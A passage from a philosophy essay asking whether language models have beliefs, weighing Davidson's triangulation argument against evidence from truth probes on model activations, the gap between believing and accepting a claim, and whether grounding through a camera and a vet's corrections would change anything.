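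We also assume, without checking, that our neighbours speak English, but we can give up that assumption when a neighbour's words don't fit what we can both see. Reading a model's output as English is reasonable too, since the people who wrote its training text used English. But this reason comes from the model's history, so it belongs to the inheritance argument and doesn't show that the model is interpretable from what it does.

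The linguist would do better with a coding agent. She could run a program herself and notice that one string tends to appear when a test fails and another when it passes. Those strings would be her first words, and she would have found them by attending to something she and the agent could both respond to.

### Can evidence from inside replace evidence from outside?

Unlike Davidson's interpreter, the linguist could also examine the model's internal states. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* favours the version of radical interpretation that allows this. Goldstein and Levinstein think that looking for beliefs among internal states is more promising than relying on behaviour, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model.

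Researchers have trained probes to predict from a model's activity whether a statement is true. If such a probe worked, and it classified "Cows have upper front teeth" as false even while the model was speaking as Buttercup, that would support the view that the model was only playing a part.

But a probe may detect something that is only correlated with truth. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that popular probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements they were trained on, according to Millière and Buckner. The probes may have been detecting whether a statement was the kind of simple positive sentence found in an encyclopedia. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that later probes have done better, but warn that a probe for truth might instead be detecting what experts widely believe.

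Friedman and Duede also doubt that current probes can distinguish believing something from accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and reason from that assumption without believing it. We would find out which she is doing by seeing whether her attitude changes with the setting and the stakes. An accepted claim can guide what a system says and fit with its other claims, just as a belief does, so someone using a probe could easily mistake one for the other.

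Friedman and Duede compare the problem with a discovery about weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings using electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals to their whole bodies. They realised only after watching the fish catch prey that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produce narrower ones. They then tried narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that we need to know how a system behaves in its environment to understand what its parts are for.

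This is a convincing case against relying on probes alone, but it supports Davidson less than it may seem to. Friedman and Duede treat conversation as a language model's environment. They suggest varying the model's training and instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it retains. Such tests could show whether the model believes that cows lack upper front teeth or only accepts it, but unless the tools reach beyond text, the tests can't show why the belief is about cows.

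We can't learn what a model's states are about by looking inside it either. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose texts have the same patterns as ours but different meanings. Every probe would give the same result for a model trained on that community's texts as for one trained on ours, so if the two models' states are about different things, the difference must come from something outside the models.

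### A condition or a source of evidence?

If triangulation is a condition on having content, a model that has never triangulated has no beliefs for an interpreter to discover. We may still find it useful to say that it believes cows lack upper front teeth, as we might say that a heat-seeking missile wants to destroy an aeroplane. This is Davidson's view, and it explains why consistent patterns in a model's words aren't enough to give it beliefs. But it depends on his claim that only a second creature can settle which cause a thought is about, and Ludwig is still not convinced that triangulation settles this.

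On the other view, triangulation is one way to find out what a speaker's thoughts are about, but something else gives them their content. Millière and Buckner describe one candidate, which Millière developed with Dimitri Coelho Mollo. Preference training keeps the internal states that help a model give factually accurate answers, so those states may acquire the function of representing the world. If this is right, a text-only model could have thoughts about cows, and images or a body would be neither necessary nor sufficient for such thoughts. A remaining difficulty is that raters often reward answers they believe, whether or not those answers are true.

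The objections to Davidson's argument make the second view easier to defend, but it doesn't follow that models have beliefs. Someone who holds that view must still show that a model's dispositions are stable enough for the model to have beliefs, a question Goldstein and Levinstein left open.

Suppose a vet now shows the inside of many cows' mouths to a model that has a camera, and they discuss what they see. The model learns to tell her when she has mistaken the pad for teeth, and accepts her corrections when it is wrong. On Davidson's view, exchanges like these could help give the model beliefs about cows' teeth that it couldn't have had before. On the other view, the model may have had such beliefs already, and the vet has found a better way to check whether it does.
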